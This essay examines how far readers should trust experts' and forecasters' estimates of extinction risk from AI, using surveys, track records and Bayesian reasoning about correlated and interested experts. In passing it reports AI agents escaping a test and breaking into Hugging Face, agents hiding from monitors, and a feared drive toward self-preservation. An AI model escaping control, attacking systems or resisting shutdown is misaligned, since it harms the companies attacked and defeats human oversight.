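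Experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates of catastrophe when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) told them to assume rapid progress, and they may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, a new measurement put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panellists who now expect faster progress should arguably raise their estimates of catastrophe too.

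A good record of forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, whether the forecaster is a person or an AI program. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this success fades on less traditional ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to test a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which is "not wholly satisfactory" if the forecast is that everyone will die. He also reports that Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

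FRI is trying to get around this with a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts, introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard includes smaller disasters, down to those that kill a thousand people, because people will be able to see whether they happen. A program that was badly wrong about small disasters would deserve less trust about large ones. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would be weaker evidence that it can predict large ones, because an AI takeover differs from a faulty car update in more than scale.

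Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask whether you would believe them if they gave an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. You would want to see evidence, and they think governments should ask for evidence behind extinction estimates too. Narayanan advises FRI's panel, so he isn't hostile to forecasting in general. He objects that nobody has a tested method for estimating extinction risk.

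These authors are right that putting a number on the risk doesn't make the estimate credible. But a government that ignores all such estimates still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were tiny or impossible to reduce.

Some alarming surveys aren't about extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports an MIT-led study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But financial losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Russell puts the cost of Chernobyl at a trillion dollars, ten times that threshold.

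### Why experts disagree

Severin Field wanted to know what lies behind these differences. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Participants said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but weren't asked for a probability of extinction.

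Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Norvig, who has called computers tools, differs from Russell in a similar way.

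The clusters overlap, though. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that it gets exaggerated.

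Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. He asked participants about *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for Russell's point about machines staying switched on and acquiring resources. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The better participants knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

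But the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, in some cases by Russell. They liked Russell's best, but none of the passages clearly changed their minds. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good explanation should have reduced it, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

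The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less than the other participants about the more difficult machine learning concepts. But there were only about ten of them, most from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work, so we can't infer much from them about safety researchers in general.

### Track records

Another way to judge experts is by their past predictions. Wooldridge, Norvig and Russell have made few that are precise enough to score, and the one attributed to Norvig is second-hand.

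| Author and date | Prediction | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norvig, 2012 | AGI is probably a few centuries away | He said in 2023 that it had arrived, but perhaps by an easier definition |
| Russell, June 2020 | About another decade of progress without major new ideas, then a stall unless older ideas return | Progress has continued; too early to check the stall |
| Wooldridge, October 2020 | "True" AI isn't very close | Defensible by his standard, but large language models took him by surprise |
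| Wooldridge, December 2023 | ChatGPT won't crawl out of the computer and take over | It hasn't, though other agents got out of a test in July 2026 |
| Wooldridge, February 2026 | There will be an AI disaster like the Hindenburg | None so far, but he gave no deadline |
| Russell, February 2026 | A 75 per cent chance that the present push for AGI fails | Undecided |

Russell's forecast from 2020 has held up fairly well, unless the methods behind today's reasoning models count as a major new idea. Norvig and Wooldridge have both admitted, to their credit, that recent progress surprised them. Their surprise is a reason not to rely on their sense of what AI will be unable to do in ten years.

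Even a perfect record of predicting technology would be weak evidence that someone is right about extinction risk. An engineer in 1900 might have predicted the speed of future cars exactly and still had no idea how many people they would kill, because that also depended on drivers, seat belts and laws. Someone could likewise predict every advance in AI and be wrong about whether companies would keep it under control.

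Waiting to see whether humanity survives hardly helps either, because survival is weak evidence and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over the next ten years at 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year, and another puts the ten-year chance at 0.1 per cent. The first expects humanity to survive the next year with a probability of about 99 per cent and the second with about 99.99 per cent, so surviving it would give us almost no reason to believe one over the other. Over ten years the probabilities are 90 and 99.9 per cent, so even surviving the whole decade would only slightly favour the second forecaster.

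Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted by Scripps News, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is a reason to test the argument's steps separately. People can check now whether agents hide from their monitors or whether an AI can help with a dangerous experiment.

### How far one opinion should move you

Bayes' rule tells you how much to change your mind when you learn something new:

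posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Prior odds* are your odds before you hear the expert, and *posterior odds* are your odds afterwards. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the expert would make the statement if AI were going to cause extinction, divided by the probability that they would make it if AI weren't.

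Suppose a reader starts at 10 per cent and then hears Wooldridge call a takeover implausible. She thinks a professor like him would be 80 per cent likely to say this if extinction weren't coming. If it were coming, she thinks he would still be 60 per cent likely to say it, because the evidence available today would look much the same. (She has made both figures up, as anyone would have to.)

- Likelihood ratio: 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75
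- Posterior odds: 1/9 × 0.75 = 1/12
- Posterior probability: 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent

His opinion should reassure her a little, but not much more than that unless she thinks he would probably have noticed a real danger. If he would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10 per cent, however distinguished he is.

She can treat Norvig's signature on the extinction statement in the same way. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance he would sign if extinction were coming and a 20 per cent chance if it weren't, the ratio is 1.5. Starting again from 10 per cent, she would go up to about 14 per cent. If she counted both men's views as independent evidence, she would finish at about 11 per cent.

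She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already examined Wooldridge's reasons and adjusted her estimate, his opinion adds only what he knows but hasn't explained. If one of his reasons fails, any opinion that depended on it deserves less weight. He made his remarks about escape before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so she would want to know what he thinks now.

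### Experts who learned from the same book

Five professors who agree with Wooldridge should reassure the reader more than one does, but probably not five times as much. If they reached their opinions independently, she could multiply her odds by 0.75 five times, lowering her estimate from 10 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. But if they all learned the same methods and rely on the same argument, all five could be making the same mistake.

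Statisticians can estimate how many independent experts a group is worth. If every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation r, then *n* experts count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, five experts count as about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred count as just under two, and adding more never takes the total past two. The table shows how this changes the reader's 10 per cent, also assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

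| Experts who call a takeover implausible | Her estimate if they are independent | Her estimate if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 5.9% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI experts' errors about extinction, but there are reasons to think it's high. So many universities have used Russell and Norvig's AIMA that a large part of the profession learned the subject from the same book. Textbook coauthors can also be teacher and student, as Barto and Sutton were. When Russell and Norvig sign the same letter, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

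*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case. Researchers asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, but warn that the answers "are not independent judgments", because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If the correlation between answers were 0.9, all 241 would count as about 1.1 independent answers.

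Alarmed experts are open to the same objection. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings made headlines in September, both worked at Anthropic, where Hubinger's job is to align AI with human values, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). People who fear AI are more likely to take a job like that. If someone in his position had a 95 per cent chance of sounding the alarm if extinction were coming and a 90 per cent chance if it weren't, his warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent.

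Company insiders have an advantage over textbook authors because they see models before the public does, but their estimates of extinction risk still differ. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts it at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates have different deadlines and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

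### Who pays them?

After Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published a series of interviews that included Nanda and Irving. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

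They should be, but it isn't obvious whether the money would lead her to overstate the danger or understate it. A company might like people to think its product is powerful enough to end the world. It might also fear that such talk will frighten customers and lead to regulation. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. This may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for someone with a good job.

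People outside the companies have interests too. Safety organizations raise money from donors who fear extinction. Kaplan, who compared extinction by AI to an alien landing, has founded several technology companies. Russell has a popular book to sell that warns readers about AI, and Wooldridge has one that reassures them. Reputation can matter as much as money. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his correct predictions.

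A stake in the answer makes a person's opinion weaker evidence if it would lead them to say the same thing whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, which is a reason to ignore the opinion, but not to believe the opposite. A tobacco company's record, for example, is no reason to doubt the company when it says that water is wet.

Opinions that hurt the speaker's own interests deserve more trust. Coxon gave up his job. Irving complained that AI companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement before they can stop, an awkward thing to say about former employers. But acting against one's interests is mainly evidence of sincerity, and people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief.

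### A mathematician tries to decide

Somebody who can't settle the question by counting experts can try to work through the arguments, as Timothy Gowers (2026) describes doing in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Gowers is a mathematician, not an AI researcher, and until recently he worried more about climate change. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

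He is frank about why he had put off thinking about it. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. That kind of reluctance can distort a person's judgement as much as a financial interest can.

Gowers thinks of the debate as having layers: the arguments that come to mind immediately, the standard replies to them, the replies to those replies, and so on. His own first argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He made arguments of this kind in a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was recorded in January 2025 but never released. He suspects they didn't interest Yudkowsky, who had heard them all before. He now asks people who dismiss the danger to find out the other side's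 replies and answer them.

A good test of an expert's opinion is whether the expert has answered the standard replies to it, because that depends on the argument and not on who is making it. When Wooldridge offered reassurance about chatbots in 2023, he didn't address the standard reply about agents. Kaplan did address agents when he complained about the missing safeguards, though he had the advantage of speaking after the Hugging Face break-in. He still needs to answer the next reply, that missing safeguards don't explain why the agents attacked another company.

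Gowers doesn't claim to be original, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. But his reading may have swayed him toward one side. He joined the institute's panel before he had studied the question closely, and his essay is largely a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Another mathematician, who works on AI safety, gave him the book, and he read it within a day. Anyone who takes the same approach would benefit from also reading a capable sceptic, such as Ernest Davis.
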